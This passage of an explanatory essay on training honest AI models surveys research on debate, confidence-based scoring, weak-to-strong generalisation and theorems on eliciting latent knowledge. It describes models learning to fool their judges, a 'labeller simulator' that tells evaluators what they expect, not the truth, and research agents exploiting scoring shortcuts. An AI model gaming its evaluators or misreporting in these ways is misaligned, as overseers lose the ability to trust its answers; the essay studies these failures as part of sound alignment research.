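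| Judge | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Carro and colleagues) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Gemma's accuracy as a judge fell from nearly 75% to no better than chance, a statistically significant drop. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but not significantly. The human result is encouraging but modest. People started below the 50% expected from guessing, and after the debate they were still wrong 42% of the time. Answering a second time could explain some of the gain, because the study had no group that answered twice without help. However, a group that heard from a single adviser also answered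 twice and did not improve, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Developers could combine debate with the selection methods from the previous section. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data, keeping only the judgements that people gave a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all judgements.

None of these experiments trained a model on the judges' verdicts, so they leave open whether a judge stays accurate once a model starts learning to please it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model wrote solutions and also wrote critiques of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and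 the reward depended on the share of votes in favour, r:

reward for the solution = r

reward for the critique = 1 − r

Without critiques, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without critiques and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers.

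The weakness of this scheme is that it rewards critiques as much for persuading the judge to reject a right answer as for exposing a wrong one. In early runs, the critiques grew longer until they won on almost every problem. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but left less room for explanations that might have helped the judge. The team thought that without such restrictions, models trained through debate would probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

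### Tools that correct for persuasive arguments

A style of argument is useful for labelling only if it helps people tell true claims from false ones. Suppose adding jargon to code reviews makes an engineer accept 90% of correct verdicts instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong verdicts instead of 40%. The engineer has become easier to convince but no better at judging code. Showing an input that makes the program fail is a better argument, because only broken code has such an input.

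Cotra suggested finding out which patterns of argument convince people of true things more often than false ones, and training AI debaters to use them. The labeller would then read an ordinary debate with fewer tricks in it. Alternatively, a tool could flag suspicious passages or provide a checklist. Developers would reward the debater or the tool for making labellers more accurate on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the benefit carries over to questions without known answers.

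In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetorical tricks matter. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. Each trick supported the true accusation as often as the false one.

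Across 369 people, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them. The team had kept only debates in which a trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in typical debates. Only 30% of participants identified the side with the trick. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warnings might therefore help, although people who spot tricks may just be more careful readers.

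Speaking order mattered more than any of this. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can at least balance this out by showing each debate in both orders. Liu and colleagues also suggested checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, as researchers have proposed for courtroom judges, but did not test them on debates. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations, but nobody has shown that telling people to look for such evidence improves their accuracy.

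### A better-informed audience

Cotra doubted that better evaluators could make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. In the *Appendices* to her 2022 report, she imagined an AI model called Alex answering third-graders' questions while sixth-graders score its honesty. Alex then answers sixth-graders' questions while ninth-graders score it, and so on through higher grades. The designers hope Alex will learn that someone better informed is always checking, and that honesty is the safe choice.

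She objected that the chain has to end somewhere. Alex could work out who the best-informed available evaluators are and act as if they were scoring every answer. It would then stop telling third-graders what they want to hear, but it could still exploit those evaluators' mistakes. In her medieval example, hiring the most brilliant scholars in Europe would not have made honesty the best strategy.

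She also thought evaluators could be wrong about what counts as a good argument. The Church's scholars would give Scripture and papal declarations more weight than astronomical observations, so asking Alex to justify its answers might not help. She had similar doubts about debate, because nobody had shown how to break a question such as "is this action honest?" into parts simple enough for everyone to judge correctly.

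The objection is strong if honest answers have to earn more reward than dishonest ones, but they don't have to if something else favours honesty. Suppose help reduces the predictable errors in the engineer's 100,000 labels from 2,000 to 100. The honesty gap would fall from 13,300 bits to about 660, and a 1,000-bit bias towards honesty, as in the previous section's example, would then outweigh it. Cotra allowed for this in her reply to the commenter on her post.

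### Why the hardest errors remain

Reducing the number of wrong labels does not reduce the gap by the same proportion. An engineer who overlooked a bug will usually accept a correction at once, but one with a misconception may reject it. For example, if the assistant points out that a function wrongly gives February 2100 a 29th day, an engineer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year may insist that the function is right. Quoting the calendar rules might settle that dispute, but in many disputes there are no such rules to quote.

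Suppose the assistant eliminates 90% of the engineer's 3,000 slips but only half of the 2,000 predictable errors. The number of wrong labels falls by almost three-quarters, from 5,000 to 1,300, but the honesty gap only halves, to about 6,600 bits. Of the remaining errors, 77% are predictable.

Training makes this problem worse when the model writes its own answers, as in RLHF, because mistakes that the labeller catches lose reward and become rarer, while those the labeller misses earn reward and become more common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. If the assistant reliably catches paging bugs, the model learns to avoid them, but training doesn't teach it to avoid bugs that the assistant misses or that the engineer refuses to believe in. Labels audited early in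 training could therefore look safer than they will be later.

Asking more people removes random mistakes but not misconceptions they share, and debate has the same limit. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a source of partly random answers. A debate system can overcome the randomness by asking the judge enough times, but the safety argument for debate also has to hold when people are systematically wrong.

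## Scoring that does not punish honest answers

Labellers will still make some mistakes however much help they get, so developers can also use scoring methods that penalize an honest model less for each of those mistakes. In the worked example, an honest model lost about 6.6 bits on each of the engineer's predictable errors because training scored it on reproducing the engineer's label.

### Learning only from clear comparisons

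Christiano suggested that developers have the model write two answers to each question instead of training it to imitate labels. The labeller would say which answer was better only when confident, and training would then make the worse answer less likely. If the labeller wasn't confident, the pair would have no effect on the model.

Suppose the model writes two reviews of the paging function. One approves it, and the other says that it shows only 19 of 20 results. An engineer working alone would have recorded "correct", which would have penalized the honest review. An engineer comparing the two reviews might try 20 results and see the bug, or might be too busy to check and give no verdict, and in either case the honest review is not penalized.

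Comparisons also remove a penalty for wording, which applies even when the labels are correct. A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a model that imitates labels has to predict which wording the labeller would use. Doing this well requires a good understanding of how the labeller thinks, which a labeller simulator also needs. But an engineer who compares "drops the last result" with "omits the final item" has no reason to prefer either.

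This filter acts after the model has answered, rather than when questions are chosen, so a hard question can still be useful. For example, an engineer who can't judge time-zone code can still reject a review that criticizes a variable that isn't in the code.

This approach produces fewer updates. If the engineer reaches a confident verdict on 30% of pairs, developers who pay for 100,000 comparisons can train on only 30,000. That share will probably fall as the model improves, because two good answers are harder to tell apart. Christiano also thought that developers might still need some imitation to keep the model competitive, and the old penalty would return in that part of the training. In RLHF, a second model scores the answers, including ones the engineer would have declined to judge, so developers would have to make that model abstain too.

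### Asking the model to explain the labeller's mistake

Comparisons alone don't help when the labeller is confidently wrong. Christiano responded by aiming for labels with no errors the model could identify, which is easier than eliminating all errors.

He gave the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room, misses one that is hidden from view, and misses it again on a video. This error is predictable, and so favours dishonesty, only if the model knows about the chair and can tell that the person would miss it.

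A model in that position knows enough to explain the mistake. In the leap-year example, the engineer is 99% sure that the review approving the function is better. Developers could ask the model why the engineer might be wrong. It might reply that the engineer probably tested only 2024 and 2028 and forgot the exception for century years. If this lowers the engineer's confidence to 85%, and the threshold for a verdict is 95%, the honest review isn't penalized, even though the engineer still thinks the other review is better. Correcting the label, as in the previous section, would have required the engineer to decide that the honest review was better.

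The same leniency applies to invented explanations. A model could object to a good function by claiming that it fails when two servers adjust their clocks in the same millisecond. The engineer can't rule that out, so they give no verdict. Christiano accepted that training would not penalise a model for inventing plausible explanations. It would not favour that model either, because true explanations would also go unpenalised. The outcome would depend on inductive bias, which he hoped to shift towards honesty with a two-headed model, a form of regularisation. He thought the comparison scheme still had many problems and wasn't sure they could be solved.

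### Credit for admitting doubt

A model can also lose points for being honest about its own uncertainty. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting doubt, even when p is tiny.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for an author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

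Their remedy resembles the scoring of exams that deduct points for wrong answers, as older versions of the American SAT did. Each question comes with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (Kalai and colleagues list the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3). A 50% guess scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so "I don't know" is the better response. An answer that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.6 on average.

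Kalai and colleagues want each question to include its threshold, t, so that a model can answer more readily when t is 0.5 than when it is 0.9. Developers can check whether the model adjusts this way by comparing its error rates at different thresholds.

The main risk is that the model abstains too often. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer is penalized 9 points, so a model that is right 85% of the time loses half a point per answer on average. It scores better by saying "I don't know" every time, though many users would rather have the 85% answer. The problem could be worse early in training. A model that gets 30% of hard questions right would average −1.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, and might learn to abstain from all of them. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model tries, so the model might never discover the ones that would have earned points.

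Kalai and colleagues proposed their scoring for benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a related idea in training. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence as a number. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and the two parts have equal weight:

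reward = c − (q − c)²

A model with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence, and 0 if it claims to be certain. In general, its average score is highest, at p², when it states its true chance p of being right. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It also never has to abstain, because a wrong answer given with low confidence lowers its score only slightly.

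Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. They also note that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems.

### When the grader is wrong

Both schemes depend on the grader knowing the right answer. In the leap-year example, where the engineer wrongly marks "correct" as the right answer, the scores are:

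| Model's answer | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty grading, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" (honest) | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Correct" (labeller simulator) | 1 | 1 |

The honest answer scores 1 point less than the simulator's under right-or-wrong grading and 4 points less with the penalty. Penalties for wrong answers reduce the disadvantage of admitting doubt but increase the disadvantage of disagreeing with the labeller. They also encourage a model to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but expects the engineer to reject it.

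The Brier score has the same weakness. An honest "incorrect" with 99% confidence earns about −0.98, while "correct" with 99% confidence earns almost 1. Over many such labels, the model would learn to state how likely the engineer is to agree with it rather than how likely it is to be right. Both kinds of scoring therefore work much better for questions with a dependable answer key than for questions that rest on an engineer's opinion.

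People who grade answers by overall impression may give no credit for doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. Developers would probably need to set the score for "I don't know" by a fixed rule.

### A loss that lets the model disagree

Developers can instead keep the labels but let the model's own opinion count against them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human labeller. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger "student" model on those labels. They then compared the student with a ceiling, which was the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct answers:

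performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the labeller and the ceiling. A student that only imitated its labeller would recover none of it.

Their auxiliary confidence loss mixes two penalties:

loss = (1 − α) × penalty for differing from the label + α × penalty for differing from the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no

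The second penalty pushes the model to be more confident in its current answers. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rose from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The team set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as "yes", which matched their balanced datasets. This is practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

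In the code-review example, suppose α is 0.75, the engineer's label is "correct", and the honest model is 99% sure that the function is broken. The model's penalty for contradicting the label falls to a quarter of the original 6.6 bits, and its penalty for agreeing with itself is almost zero. Over 2,000 predictable errors, the honesty gap falls from 13,300 bits to about 3,300.

The labeller simulator still scores higher under the mixed loss, but training no longer pushes an honest model to reverse its answer when a label is wrong. If the label is "correct" and the true answer is "incorrect", the ordinary loss trains the model towards full confidence in "correct". The mixed loss on that label is lowest when the model gives "incorrect" a probability of 75%, so the model only becomes less sure of its answer.

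The second penalty also protects a model that has already become a labeller simulator, by reinforcing its confidence in "correct". The confidence loss tends to preserve whichever policy the model has when α becomes large. Before that, the labels mostly determine what the model learns, so a model that learns the engineer's habits early could keep them.

### What the student models recovered

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students nearly always outperformed their labellers, even with the ordinary loss. How much of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

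| Task | Gap recovered with the ordinary loss | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest labeller and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest labellers, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling for the next |
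| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the answers first, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss helped most when the student was far larger than its labeller, and slightly hurt smaller students. No method worked on every task. The weak result on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer is the most worrying for honesty, because RLHF's reward comes from such predictions.

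The students also copied some of their labellers' mistakes. They agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right, which can't happen without shared mistakes. For example, if a labeller is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. The confidence loss reduced this copying.

When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues compared stopping at the student's most accurate point, which requires correct answers to identify, with stopping according to the weak labels. For large differences in size, stopping at the most accurate point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap with the ordinary loss and about 5 more with the confidence loss.

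Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold with human labellers. Their students had not been trained to predict small models, whereas future models will have read a vast amount of human writing and will probably find human errors easy to predict.

In a simpler experiment, the team varied the kind of error and kept its frequency the same. The student did much better than the labeller when the wrong labels were random, but little better when it could reproduce the labeller's reasoning exactly. When the team added random errors to the labels in the second case, the student ended up about as accurate as the labeller had been without them, because it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. In the same way, a model trained on the engineer's labels could learn to ignore the slips and still learn the false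 rule that every fourth year is a leap year.

Later work supports the idea that too much training on flawed labels is harmful. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the labeller must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more labels from a teacher model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. We would expect this if the reward for imitation grows with the amount of data.

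### Stronger results in 2026

By 2026, some experiments had recovered almost the whole gap, though the measures differ. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared students trained using a label filter with students trained on correct answers. In eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, the students trained using the filter were statistically level in five and ahead in one. The researchers measured improvement from the student's accuracy before training, not from the labeller's accuracy.

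That choice makes a large difference. The biggest Qwen student scored 79.4% before any training, compared with 52.6% for its labeller and 87.0% for the same student after training on correct answers. By the 2023 measure, it would have recovered 78% of the gap between its labeller and the student trained on correct answers before it learned anything from the labels. A student that was already good can therefore score high on that measure as long as flawed labels do it little damage.

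In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the older measure on a harder test. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to judge chatbot answers using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%.

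One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how trustworthy each label is and combines that with the student model's own estimate. In the code-review example, suppose the model puts the probability that the leap-year function is broken at 99%. The method estimates that the engineer approves 98% of working date functions and 90% of broken ones. The engineer's approval is then almost no evidence that the function works, and the combined estimate stays at about 99%. For a sorting function, suppose the model puts the probability of a bug at 80%, but the engineer approves only 2% of broken sorting functions. The engineer's approval then lowers the estimate to about 8%. Developers train the model on these combined estimates instead of the raw labels, so an honest answer about the leap-year function would score better than the simulator's.

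The agents succeeded partly because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and received a score for each. They never saw the correct answers, but the scores were based on them, so the answers still guided the agents' choice of method. Developers can't search this way on questions whose answers nobody knows. Some agents also exploited shortcuts. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the labeller. The researchers disqualified such entries.

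The methods also transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second-best method relies heavily on the student's own initial predictions, which were much weaker on code. When they tried the method that combines labels with the student's opinion on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's opinions poorly, since they asked only for a one-word choice between two answers.

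Letting a model overrule its labels protects its false beliefs as much as its true ones, as the poor result on code illustrates. If the leap-year function had been correct and the model's 99% confidence mistaken, the calculation would have been the same. Training would then have reinforced the model's error, and the engineer's correct label would have done almost nothing to stop it.

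## Why perfect labels do not guarantee an honest model

Suppose a year of bug reports lets the developers find and discard every function that the engineer judged wrongly. The honesty gap is then zero, because the honest policy and the labeller simulator give the same answer to every remaining question. The labels now favour neither policy, so training could produce either one. Astral Codex Ten describes which one emerges as depending on "inscrutable AI reasons" or a coin flip. The two policies will still disagree when somebody asks about code that the engineer would misjudge.

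Cotra said that honesty could at best tie with dishonesty, and thought that even a tie would probably take "particularly clever training schemes, extraordinary caution, or both". She suspected that a tie would still be more likely to result in the dishonest strategy, but she did not defend that claim.

### Drawing the problem as a diagram

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem informally in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from a circle to a square means that the decision-maker can see that fact.

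In the code review diagram, the circles include the text of the function, the engineer's verdict (E), and whether the function really works (Y). The model's answer (D) is a square with an arrow from the text. The reward (U) is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U because developers can't base a reward directly on a fact they can't see.

A variable is observable for a decision-maker if it has an arrow into the decision, and latent if it doesn't. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. Two parties can see the same data and draw different conclusions. For example, a drone might stream its laser-scanner readings to an operator who can't interpret them, while the drone's AI works out the shapes of nearby objects from them. The paging bug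 is similar, since the engineer and the model read the same code.

### Truthful, honest and capable

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's best guess. An answer y is honest when no other answer ŷ is more probable in the model's own picture of the world:

P(Y = y | what the model sees) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the model sees)

One example is a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats their mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

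A robustly capable model earns the highest possible expected reward no matter how circumstances change. Suppose a model earns reward for reporting the actual wind speed and learns that the gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable model would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind speed from other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently capable models with enough information to work out the answer, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. If developers could reward every true answer and no false one, they would therefore also be rewarding honesty in these models. But they can only reward answers the evaluator believes are true.

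### When the labels contain learnable mistakes

An evaluator makes a learnable mistake when the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth:

most likely E, given what the model sees ≠ most likely Y, given what the model sees

The paper's Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which is another name for a labeller simulator.

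The model is rewarded for matching the engineer's verdict, so the best policy is to always give the verdict the engineer is most likely to reach. When a function gives February 2100 a 29th day, the engineer will most likely call it "correct", although the model's best guess is that it is "incorrect". A robustly capable model follows the best policy, so it answers "correct". Such a model therefore can't be honest if the engineer makes even one kind of learnable mistake, however many other labels are right.

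Slips don't have this effect, because the model can't predict them. The definition also leaves out some errors that are partly predictable. Suppose the engineer approves 30% of functions with a certain bug. The most likely verdict is still "incorrect", so a model rewarded only for matching the verdict does best by telling the truth. But under the logarithmic loss from the worked example, an honest model that is 99% sure of the bug would lose about 2.0 bits per function on average, while a simulator that gives approval a 30% probability would lose about 0.9.

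The theorem also assumes that the model's answer doesn't affect anything else that determines its reward. This is true if an engineer labels the code before seeing the model's review, but not in RLHF when a persuasive review can change the engineer's mind, as happened with the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### When the labels are perfect

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes on the training questions but would make some on other questions. It applies to training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Such a strategy may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

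To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a model that tries to give the most probable true answer with one that tries to match the evaluator. During training, the same answers achieve both goals, so both models are robustly capable there. Outside training, the goals require different answers to at least one question. Since the strategy could produce any robustly capable model, it could produce the one that tries to match the evaluator.

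In the code-review example, the model might train on 30,000 sorting and formatting functions, all of which the engineer judged correctly. Someone then asks it about the calendar function. The honest policy answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct", but no training label favored one over the other.

If the training set also included leap-year functions labelled by expert auditors, training would penalise a model that imitates only the engineer, but not one that imitates the engineer and the auditors together. The theorem would apply again if the engineer and auditors together could be wrong about anything outside the training set.

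The same reasoning applies to a policy that is honest only about easy questions. Friedl and colleagues show in a more general lemma that an indifferent strategy may produce a model with any goal that fits the training questions equally well, even if that goal leads to very bad results elsewhere.

Economists have ways to make people reveal what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. This works because the winner actually receives the object. But a model in use may receive no reward for its answer about February 2100, so its honesty has to come from what it learned on other questions.

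### A possibility without a probability

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce a simulator. Much of this follows from the definition of indifference, under which training could produce any capable model, including a dishonest one. The theorem adds that the simulator is among the capable models even when every label is right.

How likely the simulator is depends on inductive bias. In a simplified picture, which is not from the paper, training picks between the two policies at random. Each bit of bias towards honesty doubles the odds of the honest policy, and each bit of the honesty gap halves them:

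odds of honest policy to simulator = 2^(bias towards honesty − honesty gap)

With perfect labels, a 10-bit bias towards honesty gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the honest policy over the simulator, and a 10-bit bias the other way gives the simulator the same advantage. The theorem is compatible with both. A tie is also fragile under this formula. If the bias favours honesty by 10 bits, one predictable error that shifts the odds by 6.6 bits reduces them to about 10 to 1, and a second makes them about 10 to 1 against honesty. Gradient descent doesn't literally choose policies this way, and nobody has measured the bias.

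Theorem 5.1 covers every robustly capable agent, but an agent must be exactly optimal to count as one. The 30,000 surest labels in the earlier table include 24 predictable errors, so an honest model would miss 0.08% of the available reward under right-or-wrong scoring. That model would not count as robustly capable, although a real training run could easily end with it.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. But a model might understand programs through concepts that no engineer has, and then it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer about "correctness". Without this assumption, honesty would probably be harder to achieve, because the model would also need to learn to translate its concepts into the developers'.

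According to the paper's abstract, no strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can produce honesty with certainty. The formal theorem is narrower. It covers only indifferent strategies, so it doesn't rule out a training process that favours honest models over equally capable simulators. However, indifference is defined by what developers know, so a strategy would still count as indifferent even if gradient descent had a strong bias towards honesty that nobody could demonstrate.

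### Is honesty the more natural policy?

Many people expect such a bias. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he talked to expected to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano thought it was too early to conclude that the problem was hard, and wanted to find the simplest case in which honest generalisation fails.

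The optimism comes from the intuition that honesty takes fewer steps. A model that has found the paging bug only has to report it, whereas a simulator must also work out whether the engineer would notice it. But Christiano had pointed out that a model can reuse its existing ability to predict people, and the commenter who proposed judging answers together had added that learning human concepts already teaches a model how people think.

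A newsletter summary posted under Christiano's piece describes a less deliberate way for a model to go wrong. The model might first translate what it knows into human concepts or observations and then work out its answer from those, losing anything the translation leaves out. A model reviewing code might reduce a function to "tidy, and passes the usual tests" and then sincerely conclude that it is correct, without predicting anything about the engineer.

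In the *Appendices* to her report, Cotra considered three arguments that training favours honesty. One is that lying is harder than telling the truth for models, as it is for people. She replied that people lie when they expect to gain enough from it, as undercover agents do. She also suspected that people find lying hard because of their evolutionary history, although she found it plausible that training could give models the same difficulty.

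Another argument is that a model learns early in training, while it is still bad at deception, that tricks get punished, and that it keeps this aversion later, as most children taught not to steal do. Cotra answered that a model might just as well pick up other attitudes that happened to go with early success, such as curiosity. The model might also already understand reward from text it was trained on earlier, in which case it would skip the early stage this argument relies on.

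The last argument is that gradient descent often generalises better than theory predicts. Cotra thought this meant that gradient descent is surprisingly good at finding models that would get high reward in new situations, which is different from finding the models we hope for. She said she would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly predict the particular ways gradient descent falls short. For example, they might correctly predict that a model that can recognise red, and is rewarded for approaching red objects, would approach purple ones instead.

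Most of her objections apply to a model that gets more reward for being dishonest. She accepted that if honesty were rewarded almost as much, the model could become honest because honesty is more natural, though she called this far from certain. Her arguments are therefore much weaker when the labels are nearly perfect than when they come from ordinary human feedback.

Another commenter on her report argued that gradient descent changes a model gradually, so a model must be clumsy at manipulation before it becomes skilled. If developers reliably punish clumsy manipulation, training should never produce the skilled kind. Others replied that skill can increase very quickly, and that a model could consider deception, reject it as too risky, and adopt it after becoming more persuasive.

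The argument also offers little protection against the labeller simulator in code review. Early in training, a model that can't detect subtle bugs may honestly approve tidy code. Later it learns to detect the bugs, but if the training set contains only functions that the engineer judges correctly, no label may ever contradict the old habit, and the model becomes a simulator without first having lied clumsily.

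In recent work reported on its alignment blog, OpenAI took versions of a model from successive stages of reinforcement learning and tested them on cases where different authorities wanted different behaviour. The model's tendency to follow the grader's preference grew over training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Its honesty in tests also depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. This suggests that attention to the grader develops naturally in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show what would happen in supervised training with perfect labels.

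People have the same dispute about training models to confess. One commenter accepts that *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is probably true today, but doubts that it will hold much further.

### What a tie-breaker would have to do

The honest model and the simulator give the same answers to the labelled questions, so anything that breaks the tie has to depend on something else, such as the model's internal workings or its answers to unlabelled questions. Because real labels are never perfect, it must also favour honesty strongly enough to outweigh the honesty gap that remains. And it has to separate honest models from simulators. Continuing training until the model reaches a certain level of skill favours skilled models over unskilled ones, but it doesn't separate an honest model from an equally skilled simulator.

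A tie-breaker can also favour a different dishonest policy. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding models for giving more varied answers. A simulator could earn this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find plausible. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating the model's knowledge, this trick is also simpler than translating it.

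*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of quality levels, and then ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model has learned to extrapolate from those levels towards the truth. But it could instead learn to predict what people expect an ideal evaluator to approve, and it would score just as well at every level of oversight that developers can provide.

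## Asking several copies or versions of a model the same question

When developers have no label they trust, they can ask different versions of a model the same question and check whether the answers agree, as Cotra suggests. This consistency check compares answers with each other instead of with a known truth. Detectives question witnesses separately for the same reason: accounts tend to agree when people report what they saw, but not when each person makes up a story alone.

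### How the check works

Developers first choose which versions to ask. The easiest option is to ask one model the same question several times. Its answers can differ because models choose their words partly at random. Repeated samples mostly expose answers the model is unsure of, and rewording the question exposes answers that depend on the phrasing. Developers can also ask checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training, or models that other teams trained separately. If an early checkpoint reports the paging bug and a later one approves the same function, the model may have learned to give answers the engineer likes, although the earlier answer may have been correct by chance.

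Each copy needs its own conversation, with no shared notes or files, because the easiest way to agree with another copy is to repeat its answer. *PROVE* (2026) calculates this incentive for agents that review each other's work. If a peer is right with probability p and the reviewer has no evidence, accepting the work earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). When the peer is right 90% of the time, accepting earns an average of 9 points and rejecting earns 1, so agents that learn from this feedback drift towards accepting work without evidence.

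The next step is to decide which answers match, which is hard in free text. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Farquhar and colleagues that sorts answers into groups by meaning. A language model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other, the new one joins that group, and otherwise it starts a group of its own. Developers can then measure how spread out the answers are:

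entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group) × log₂(share of answers in that group)

Ten answers have an entropy of 0 bits if they are all in one group and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two.

The two-way rule can be too strict. "Drops the last result whenever the total is a multiple of ten" implies "shows only 19 of 20 results", but the second answer doesn't imply the first, so the rule would treat two honest descriptions of the paging bug as a disagreement. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 other answers by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. Matching also takes a lot of compute because, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

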